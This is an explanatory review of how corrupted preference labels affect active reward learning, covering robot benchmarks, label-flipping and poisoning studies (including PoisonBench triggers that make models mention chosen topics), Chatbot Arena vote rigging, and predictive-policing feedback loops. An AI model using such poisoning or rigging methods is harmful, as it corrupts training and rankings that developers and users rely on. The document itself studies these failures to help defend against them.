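*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of this kind. The policy acts, and the learner stores its experience. In each feedback session, a query rule picks pairs of short clips from the stored experience, and the teacher says which clip in each pair is better. The learner then refits the reward model and trains the policy on it. The teacher is either always right or has one of five flaws: it flips 10% of its answers, chooses erratically when the clips are close in quality, gives more weight to the end of a clip, declares near-equal clips tied, or skips pairs in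 which neither clip is good.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods worked fairly well when the labels were correct, including when the teacher declared ties or skipped pairs, but often did poorly when the teacher flipped answers or chose erratically.

#### Do disagreement queries keep their lead?

Lee and colleagues compared several query rules for PEBBLE, the better of the two methods, on a four-legged walking robot. Choosing pairs on which several reward models disagreed, or pairs with the least certain predicted outcome, gave better results than choosing at random. Rules that spread the queries over different kinds of behaviour did no better than random choice.

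The uncertainty-based rules performed better even though they selected more tied pairs. Lee and colleagues explain this advantage without separately discussing the teacher that flips answers, so it is unclear whether the advantage shrinks when labels are wrong.

Later studies adopted disagreement queries and dropped the random control. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used disagreement queries in every experiment because they had most reliably produced the best policies in B-Pref. One of its teachers gives wrong answers on 10% of the pairs. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) combines the flaws of B-Pref's teachers in a single teacher, which skips poor pairs, calls close pairs ties, draws the remaining answers at random from a Bradley–Terry model that favours the end of a clip, and then flips some of them. These teachers make the benchmarks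 more realistic, but without a random control the experiments can't show how much of the damage comes from query selection.

Lee and colleagues also varied the number of questions per session while keeping the total the same. A decreasing schedule doubled the first batch, and an increasing one halved it. Neither gave a large gain on most tasks, but they tested this only with a teacher that never makes mistakes. The size of the first batch could matter more when early labels are corrupted, because it determines how many labels the learner has before it first uses them to choose questions.

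#### Error rates up to 30%

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, tested learners that all used disagreement queries, with five error rates of up to 30%. The table compares PEBBLE with MRN, a method designed to need fewer labels, and with RIME, which is meant to filter out wrong ones. Scores are total reward per episode for the walking tasks and success rate for the hammer task, and higher is better.

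| Task | Teacher | PEBBLE | MRN | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | Always right | 877 | 914 | 959 |
| Two-legged walking | Flips answers | 692 | 537 | 838 |
| Four-legged walking | Always right | 620 | 683 | 678 |
| Four-legged walking | Flips answers | 209 | 140 | 416 |
| Hammer | Always right | 37% | 67% | 56% |
| Hammer | Flips answers | 26% | 6% | 42% |

The rows with flipped answers are averages over the five error rates. MRN had higher averages than PEBBLE when the labels were correct, although the differences were often within the variation between runs. With flipped answers, MRN did worse than PEBBLE on all three tasks. Two other methods that aim to use labels efficiently also fell behind PEBBLE. Cheng and colleagues conclude that pursuing label efficiency makes a learner rely too heavily on the quality of each label. These methods change how the learner uses its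 labels, not which comparisons it asks about, so the result concerns the direct effect of wrong labels.

More labels only partly offset the damage from wrong ones. With 500 labels on the two-legged walking task, RIME scored 909 at a 10% error rate, 806 at 20% and 493 at 30%. Doubling the labels to 1,000 raised the 30% score to 741. If errors are random, a yes-or-no label carries at most 0.53 bits of information at a 10% error rate and 0.12 bits at 30%. By that measure, a learner would need about 4.5 times as many labels at 30% to get the same information as at 10%, which is consistent with doubling not being enough.

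Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to train a one-legged robot to do backflips. Almost 40% of the students' answers disagreed with a reward function that experts had written. RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 answers and did much better than PEBBLE. If 40% of the answers had been wrong at random, all 100 together would have carried at most 3 bits of information. The disagreements were therefore probably concentrated on close calls, or reflected a different idea of a good backflip. A simulated teacher that flips easy and hard comparisons equally often may exaggerate the harm done by careless people, but not by people who flip answers deliberately.

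#### Do early reward errors accumulate?

The best evidence is a sharp drop in performance that Cheng and colleagues saw in PEBBLE at an error rate of 30%. PEBBLE first trains its policy to explore widely without any labels, so that the first clips are varied. The drop came when the policy started to follow a reward model fitted to the first few answers. Cheng and colleagues explain that the biased reward model gives the policy a poor learning signal, which erases what it gained from exploration.

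To reduce the drop, they first train the reward model to imitate the exploration reward instead of starting it from random values. With this warm start, the drop was smaller and the policy recovered faster.

RIME also filters labels using the current reward model. It ignores labels that the model rates as very unlikely and reverses those to which the model gives a probability of less than 1 in 1,000. If the first labels teach the model a wrong preference, the filter may discard or reverse the honest labels that would have corrected it. This false certainty affects which answers the learner accepts, and it can happen even if the learner keeps asking about the comparison.

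Cheng and colleagues tested each part separately. The walking runs used 500 labels at the 10% error rate and 1,000 at 30%, and the button-pressing runs used 20,000.

| Parts in use | Walking, 10% errors | Walking, 30% errors | Button pressing, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 749 | 431 | 22% |
| Warm start only | 821 | 483 | 26% |
| Filter only | 688 | 457 | 65% |
| Both | 909 | 741 | 80% |

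With few labels, the filter did little or nothing without a warm start but helped a lot after one. With 20,000 labels, it helped even without a warm start. Cheng and colleagues explain that early on the filter has too little data to tell wrong labels from right ones. The averages come from five runs and vary widely, but the pattern suggests that a poor first reward model does lasting harm mainly when labels are scarce.

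These experiments don't measure how the errors changed the pool of clips. A worse policy produces worse clips, so the teacher may see fewer examples of good behaviour. Two features of PEBBLE limit this effect, and a loop that compares only the newest behaviour has neither. PEBBLE keeps its old clips, so the query rule can still pick behaviour from before the error. It also recalculates the reward of all past experience after each update of the reward model, so once honest answers correct the model, the policy no longer learns from the wrong rewards.

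### Language models that choose their comparisons

Zhao and Jun tested active selection on Anthropic's HH data, a public collection of conversations in which people marked which of two replies was more helpful or less harmful. A pretrained language model turns each reply into a list of numbers, and the learner fits only a linear reward to those numbers. It requests 50 labels at a time and refits the reward after each batch. The results are averaged over 50 runs.

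Zhao and Jun's greedy rule, which combines the width of the model's confidence interval with the estimated gap, was consistently the most accurate. The near-tie rule was less accurate at first but later reached a comparable accuracy. A design that, according to Zhao and Jun, does not use the labels did well early but then improved little.

They also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight new replies to each of 1,000 prompts. Two other reward models generally rated the greedy rule's picks above those from each of the five alternatives, though some differences were within the margin of error.

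Zhao and Jun did not add corrupted labels, but their set-up gives some idea of what an early flip could do. The learner doesn't use any label to choose questions until the batch ends, so one flip in the first batch is only 2% of the evidence at that point. In a loop that refits after every answer, a flipped first answer would be 100% of the evidence for choosing the next question. Batches therefore protect against a single flip, but not against someone who controls a fixed share of the labels.

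Wrong labels should also affect the three rules differently. The design that ignores labels would suffer only the direct effect. The near-tie rule would be affected most, because it depends entirely on the estimated gap, which is least reliable in the first batches. The greedy rule should fall in between, because a wide interval can still lead it back to a comparison it has rarely tested.

Each pair in this data set has one recorded label, so asking about a pair again would return the same answer. In an experiment on such data, a learner can recover from a flipped label only through answers about other, similar pairs. With live labeling, a second judge could compare the same pair.

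### The same labels on a fixed set of comparisons

Many more studies flip labels in a finished set of comparisons. The flips can't change which pairs the set contains, so these studies measure only the direct effect of wrong labels. The order of the flips usually doesn't matter, because training uses the whole set. An active learner could do better or worse than one trained on a fixed set, depending on whether its later queries expose the error.

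#### Random errors

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) changes only the labels between its noisy and noise-free runs, which share the same initial model, stream of comparisons and test sets. Of the 300,000 noisy labels, 33.6% differ from the noise-free ones, and the trend predicted by the paper's theory still held, though slightly less tightly. The noise comes from the Bradley–Terry model, so it reflects uncertainty about close comparisons rather than corruption. The model's assumptions about errors are therefore correct, which makes it easier to recover with more data.

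*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced training labels at random, regardless of how close the comparison was. When half of the labels were replaced, the reward model's average score on RewardBench, which tests whether a model ranks the better of two replies higher, fell from 0.843 to 0.757. A random label is still right about half the time, so only about a quarter of the labels were wrong. The model lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Scores on safety questions fell less than other scores, perhaps because people's preferences are clearer there.

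#### Targeted flips

Deliberate flips can have a much larger effect on a specific outcome. Wu and colleagues flipped labels to make a reward model favour or disfavour chosen outcomes. In an experiment on the safety training of a language model, they succeeded nearly 100% of the time after flipping 0.3% of the labels. In many other cases, drawn from simulated control tasks and recommendation data, similar success required flipping 1–10% of the labels. Results varied greatly between tasks, and existing defences had limited effect.

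This is consistent with the mild effect of random errors. Random errors point in different directions and partly cancel, and the experiments measured average accuracy. Targeted flips all push the reward model the same way, so an attacker needs to change only a few preferences. The model could pass a general test and still be wrong about the targeted outcomes, so an experiment on recovery should measure those outcomes separately.

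In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared 22 language models after altering 3% or 5% of their preference data. In one test, the altered data taught the models to mention a particular company or political topic whenever a certain phrase appeared. The rise in mentions, averaged over four topics, ranged from less than 1 percentage point to more than 80 across models. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Most models behaved almost normally when the phrase was absent, so ordinary testing would probably miss the change.

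Fu and colleagues also found a log-linear relation between the share of altered data and the size of the effect, which is a straight line when one of the two is on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that even a small amount of altered data can change a model's behaviour dramatically. Some of their tests rewrote the preferred reply instead of reversing the label, so their figures can't be converted directly into a number of flipped labels. They also scattered the altered examples at random through the data, so the results don't show the effect of altering early examples.

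#### Why the same flip does more at the start

Theory can connect these fixed data sets to an active loop. Yang and colleagues showed that, for linear reward models, flipping a preference label shifts the training gradient by the same amount whatever the current parameters. The same is true of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, if the probability of a reply depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. For general neural policies, the shift depends on the parameters.

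However, the same shift in the gradient moves the fitted parameters much further when there are few labels. Suppose a reward model has one weight and every comparison has a reward gap of 1. Each label adds about 0.2 to the curvature of the training objective, and the higher the curvature, the less a given shift in the gradient moves the weight. Flipping one label moves the weight by about 1/(0.2 × 10) = 0.5 after 10 labels, and by about 0.005 after 1,000.

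In a fixed data set, only the final weight matters, and the flip shifts that weight by 0.005 wherever the flip appears in the list. An active loop chooses questions while the weight is still off by 0.5, and those questions stay in the data after the error has faded. Early flips can therefore do more harm than later ones, even though their effect on the gradient is no larger.

Yang and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of flipped labels needed to make training produce a chosen policy. The limit is the length of the clean gradient at that policy divided by 2β, where β is a training constant. The clean gradient is a sum over all comparisons, so it tends to grow with the data. For example, if each honest comparison adds 0.1β to it in the same direction, the limit is one flip with 20 comparisons and 100 flips with 2,000. The limit stays at 5% of the labels, but someone who can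 flip only a few labels might succeed only while the data set is small.

Work on added comparisons leads to a similar conclusion. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) gives upper and lower bounds on how many made-up comparisons it takes to impose a policy, both for DPO and for methods with a separate reward model. According to Yang and colleagues, this number grows in proportion to the size of the original data set.

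Yang and colleagues later proposed a defence that removes the comparisons whose flips would do the most damage. Developers can calculate this potential damage before training. It depends on how much the two replies differ in their features, not on which one the judge preferred. In the experiments, removal helped most when the flips were concentrated on the comparisons with the most potential damage.

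An active learner may collect many of these high-impact comparisons. Among pairs with the same win probability, a rule that maximises information favours those with large feature differences, where a flipped label also shifts the gradient most. Removing these pairs would discard much of what active selection gained, whereas a learner that allows for label errors can keep them.

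## What deployed systems show

Websites, police forces and AI developers run systems that use earlier records to help decide which records to collect next. A brief search found no documented case of early corrupted preference labels redirecting such a system. Cases may have gone unreported, because even the operator would have trouble noticing them.

The main difficulty is that the log doesn't record comparisons nobody asked about. If a query rule picks 500 comparisons from a pool of 10,000, the log holds 500 answers and nothing about the other 9,500. Even the recorded answers can show no sign of trouble, as in the ticket example without an error allowance. To show that wrong labels had redirected the loop, the operator would have to know which labels were wrong and run the loop again without them.

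A check that takes less work is to have the judges label some randomly chosen comparisons. If the rule has stopped selecting a kind of comparison that makes up 5% of real use, 60 random picks have about a 95% chance of including at least one of that kind.

### How leaderboards choose which models to compare

Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena and then Arena, ranks chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one.

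Past votes on Arena have some influence on which models are compared next. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, public models typically have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". An earlier version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gave extra sampling of new and leading models as an example of such an adjustment, and votes determine which models lead.

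In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how uneven the sampling was, using about 5,800 votes collected from the site between January and March 2025. For each provider, they found the largest share of one day's votes that involved a single one of its models. This peak was 34% for OpenAI and Google, 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a small start-up. The site had more than 190 models, so with equal sampling each would appear in about 1% of votes. Single-day peaks in such a small sample partly reflect chance, but Arena confirmed in its reply that it shows the best models more often, whichever company makes them. Several of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

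A model can also drop out of Arena's comparisons. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Under the policy at the time, Arena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if, among other conditions, enough models at the same or a lower price had better scores. After retirement, as with the elimination algorithm for bandits, no later vote can correct the model's score, though 3,000 votes are far more than the 150 or so samples in the bandit example.

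Arena reweights votes when it computes scores so that the sampling rates don't bias the scores. Like the weights used in active learning, this reweighting doesn't correct wrong votes or make up for votes that nobody cast.

Chance errors in early votes can also influence which models reach the public ranking, because providers may test several unreleased variants and publish only one. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The confidence intervals overlap, as Arena replied, but a provider who publishes the higher score still benefits from the luck in it. Arena estimates this advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that it fades as new votes arrive. If the score pools all votes equally, another 3,000 votes after release would halve the advantage.

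#### A leaderboard with a near-tie rule

*Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He et al., 2025) describes a live leaderboard whose sampling is much closer to the loops studied here. It collects votes inside ordinary apps and had 501,003 usable comparisons by July 2025. By default it favors pairs of models with similar scores, a near-tie rule, and it uses the latest scores to choose the next pairs.

A new model first goes through placement matches, a binary search of the existing ranking that starts with a match against the middle-ranked model. If corrupted votes decided the first match, the search would continue in the wrong half of the ranking, as in the ticket example. The near-tie rule would then pair the new model with opponents of the wrong strength.

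Recovery looks likely in this case because every later vote on the new model is evidence about a single score. If the placement puts a strong model among weak ones, honest voters will keep preferring it, its score will rise, and the rule will match it with stronger opponents. The leaderboard also gives extra weight to models with few comparisons, so a badly placed newcomer doesn't drop out of the comparisons. This is an inference from the published design, not a measured result.

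### Simulated manipulation and removed votes

The sampling rates above are observations, but the evidence on vote manipulation comes from simulations on copies of old votes, partly because researchers did not want to contaminate the real ranking.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) added dishonest votes to about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. Voting for a chosen model whenever it appears raises its rank slowly, because the model appears in only about 1% of votes. Min and colleagues cite a concurrent study, led by Yangsibo Huang, which estimated that this strategy takes over 10,000 interactions for each place gained near the bottom of the ranking and over 20,000 near the top.

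Bradley–Terry scores depend on one another, so a false vote between two other models can also change the score of the model being promoted. With 20,000 added votes, voting only on pairs that included the promoted model raised the test models by 4 places on average, while voting on every pair raised them by about 10. In a smaller and more realistic test with 25 models, where a classifier had to guess which model wrote each answer, the average gain was 3 to 5 places.

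In further runs where the chosen model never appeared in a new vote, voting only on pairs that included it gained nothing, but voting on every pair still raised it 5 or 6 places. A site therefore can't protect a ranking just by showing a suspect model less often.

Adding up to 100,000 honest votes reduced the manipulators' gains by only about one place on average, probably because the existing record was so large. Against about 1.5 million old votes, the added honest votes lower the share of 20,000 false votes only from 1.3% to 1.2%. Even with a filter that discarded surprising votes, the stronger manipulation strategy still gained 6 or more places.

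A ranking can depend on very few votes even without an attacker. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes the top-ranked model.

| Source of votes | Votes in the data | Removals that change the leader | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
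| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, expert judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

In both Chatbot Arena votes, the same version of GPT-4 lost, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large influence when the ranking model makes no allowance for errors in the votes.

The two leaders were nearly tied, so a few votes could swap them. Arena now publishes a range of possible ranks next to each score, based on confidence intervals. This makes a swap between near-equals less misleading, but Huang and colleagues found that a few votes could also change some rankings based on such intervals.

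In both studies, the added or missing votes don't affect which pairs are shown later, so the results show only the votes' direct effect. On the live site, a swap between first and second place would probably change later pairs little, since Arena shows both leaders often. A rise of ten places might bring a model noticeably more votes, but neither study measured this.

The site has also changed since these data were collected. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in September 2025 the site began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns, and since January 2026 it has applied its vote filters more consistently, with minimal changes to the rankings. In May 2026 it added a new source of votes and corrected two biases in those votes, one of which favoured the answer on the left.

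### Police records that direct police patrols

Predictive policing is the best-documented example of past records influencing what data is collected next, although most of the evidence comes from simulations. The software uses past incidents to suggest where officers should patrol, and officers then record the incidents they find there.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed drug-crime records from Oakland, California, into an algorithm published by the makers of PredPol, a commercial predictive policing product. They also estimated actual drug use from public health data. According to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*, some areas had about 200 times more recorded drug arrests than others before the algorithm ran.

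The predictive policing algorithm would have sent patrols disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, and incidents found there made it recommend those neighbourhoods more strongly. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), from Lum's organisation, adds that this feedback loop makes even initially representative records unrepresentative.

Oakland's police never ran this loop because they turned the software down, as Motherboard's *Minority Retort Why Oakland Police Turned Down Predictive Policing* reports. The Markup (2021) notes that the study used no PredPol predictions and that the company rejects the criticism, pointing out that its algorithm uses no data on race.

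#### The urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop as an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, and each ball stands for one recorded incident, red for area A and black for area B.

1. Each day, the officer draws a ball at random, patrols the area of that colour and puts the ball back.
2. If the officer finds an incident there, they add another ball of the same colour.

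Suppose crime is equally common in areas A and B, and the officer finds an incident on every visit. Each area had two incidents at the start, but a clerk filed one of B's under A, so the urn holds three balls for A and one for B. One possible run follows.

| Day | Balls for A and B | Chance of patrolling A | Area drawn | Balls afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 1 | 75% | A | 4 and 1 |
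| 2 | 4 and 1 | 80% | A | 5 and 1 |
| 3 | 5 and 1 | 83% | B | 5 and 2 |
| 4 | 5 and 2 | 71% | A | 6 and 2 |

All four new records are true, but A still has 75% of the balls. Ensign and colleagues use a known result to show that, when crime rates are equal, A's long-run share is a random draw from a Beta distribution whose parameters are the starting counts. With starting counts of 3 and 1, this share averages 75% and ends above one half in 87.5% of runs. With the correct counts of 2 and 2, it averages 50%.

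If the officer chose the area by tossing a coin, the same misfiled record would hardly matter. After 100 days the urn would hold about 53 balls for A and 51 for B, giving A a 51% share. Almost all of the lasting error therefore comes from how the officer chooses the area.

Early errors do the most harm here too. One mistake among 4 records shifts the share by 25 percentage points, while one among 400 shifts it by 0.25 points, and on average the share stays at its shifted value.

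When crime rates differ, the starting records no longer decide the final outcome, but the outcome is still wrong. If an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the urn eventually sends every patrol to B, when B should get 52%. This can take extremely long. If A starts with three times as many records as B, then, ignoring chance, B catches up only after A's records have multiplied by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

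Most preference learners avoid the basic error in the urn model, which uses the number of records as the crime rate. A Bradley–Terry model instead estimates how often an option wins the comparisons it appears in. The parallel with the urn model is closer when a policy trained on the reward model generates the options being compared.

#### The correction and its limits

Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to draw a second ball after each incident and record the incident only if the second ball is the other colour. When 75% of the balls are for A, the officer visits A on 75% of days and records a quarter of the incidents found there, and visits B on 25% of days and records three quarters. Both areas then gain 0.1875 balls a day on average, so the share drifts back to 50%. The method has the same purpose as weighting each label by 1/p, but it discards records instead.

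"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" tested its correction for feedback from patrol data on an urn model of Oakland, in which balls represent incidents and determine where patrols go. The two areas with the most past incidents started with 609 and 379 balls, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing per day. The first area should have received 56.7% of patrols. Its share rose to 100% without the correction but settled near the correct figure with it. The correction also worked on PredPol's algorithm without changes to the software, although the results stayed noisy.

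Incidents that residents report also help, because they come in no matter where the officer is. But when reported and discovered incidents counted equally, the share still settled too high, at about 60% by the paper's formula.

The correction is slow when the starting counts are very uneven. In a second test, one area had 609 balls and the other 7, so the rule would at first discard about 98% of the incidents the officers found. The correction also assumes that records match the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues warn that it might not work when they don't match, as with corrupted labels.

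### What is public about training loops

Leaderboard votes can influence training as well as rankings. Arena shares conversations with the providers whose unreleased models it tests, to help them improve those models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google received 20.4% and 19.2% of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a fixed training budget from zero to 70% raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that this test has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge.

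Votes could create a feedback loop by raising a model's rank, which brings the model more appearances and gives its provider extra data that help it win more votes. Some public evidence supports each step, but nobody has shown the effect of corrupted votes continuing through all of them.

Developers also collect preferences in rounds to train their own models. Anthropic wrote in 2022 that it updated its preference model and its policy about once a week with fresh human feedback. On such a schedule, wrong labels from one week could change the responses that judges compare the next week. But the schedule doesn't show which candidate comparisons Anthropic passed over, or whether a model's uncertainty influenced the choice.

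Academic work describes the rules for selecting queries but not a live run with corrupted labels. Melikidze and colleagues, whose loop selects comparisons by published rules, warn that the loop may amplify biases in prompts, annotators or judges, and recommend monitoring for data shifts and reward model failures. Research on attacks mostly uses finished data sets. Even with these, Yang and colleagues note that preference labels affect the trained policy less directly and less predictably than numerical rewards do. Outside researchers would need the query rule, the pool of candidates in each round, and the scores of the comparisons that the rule did not choose to study how corrupted labels affect later selection.
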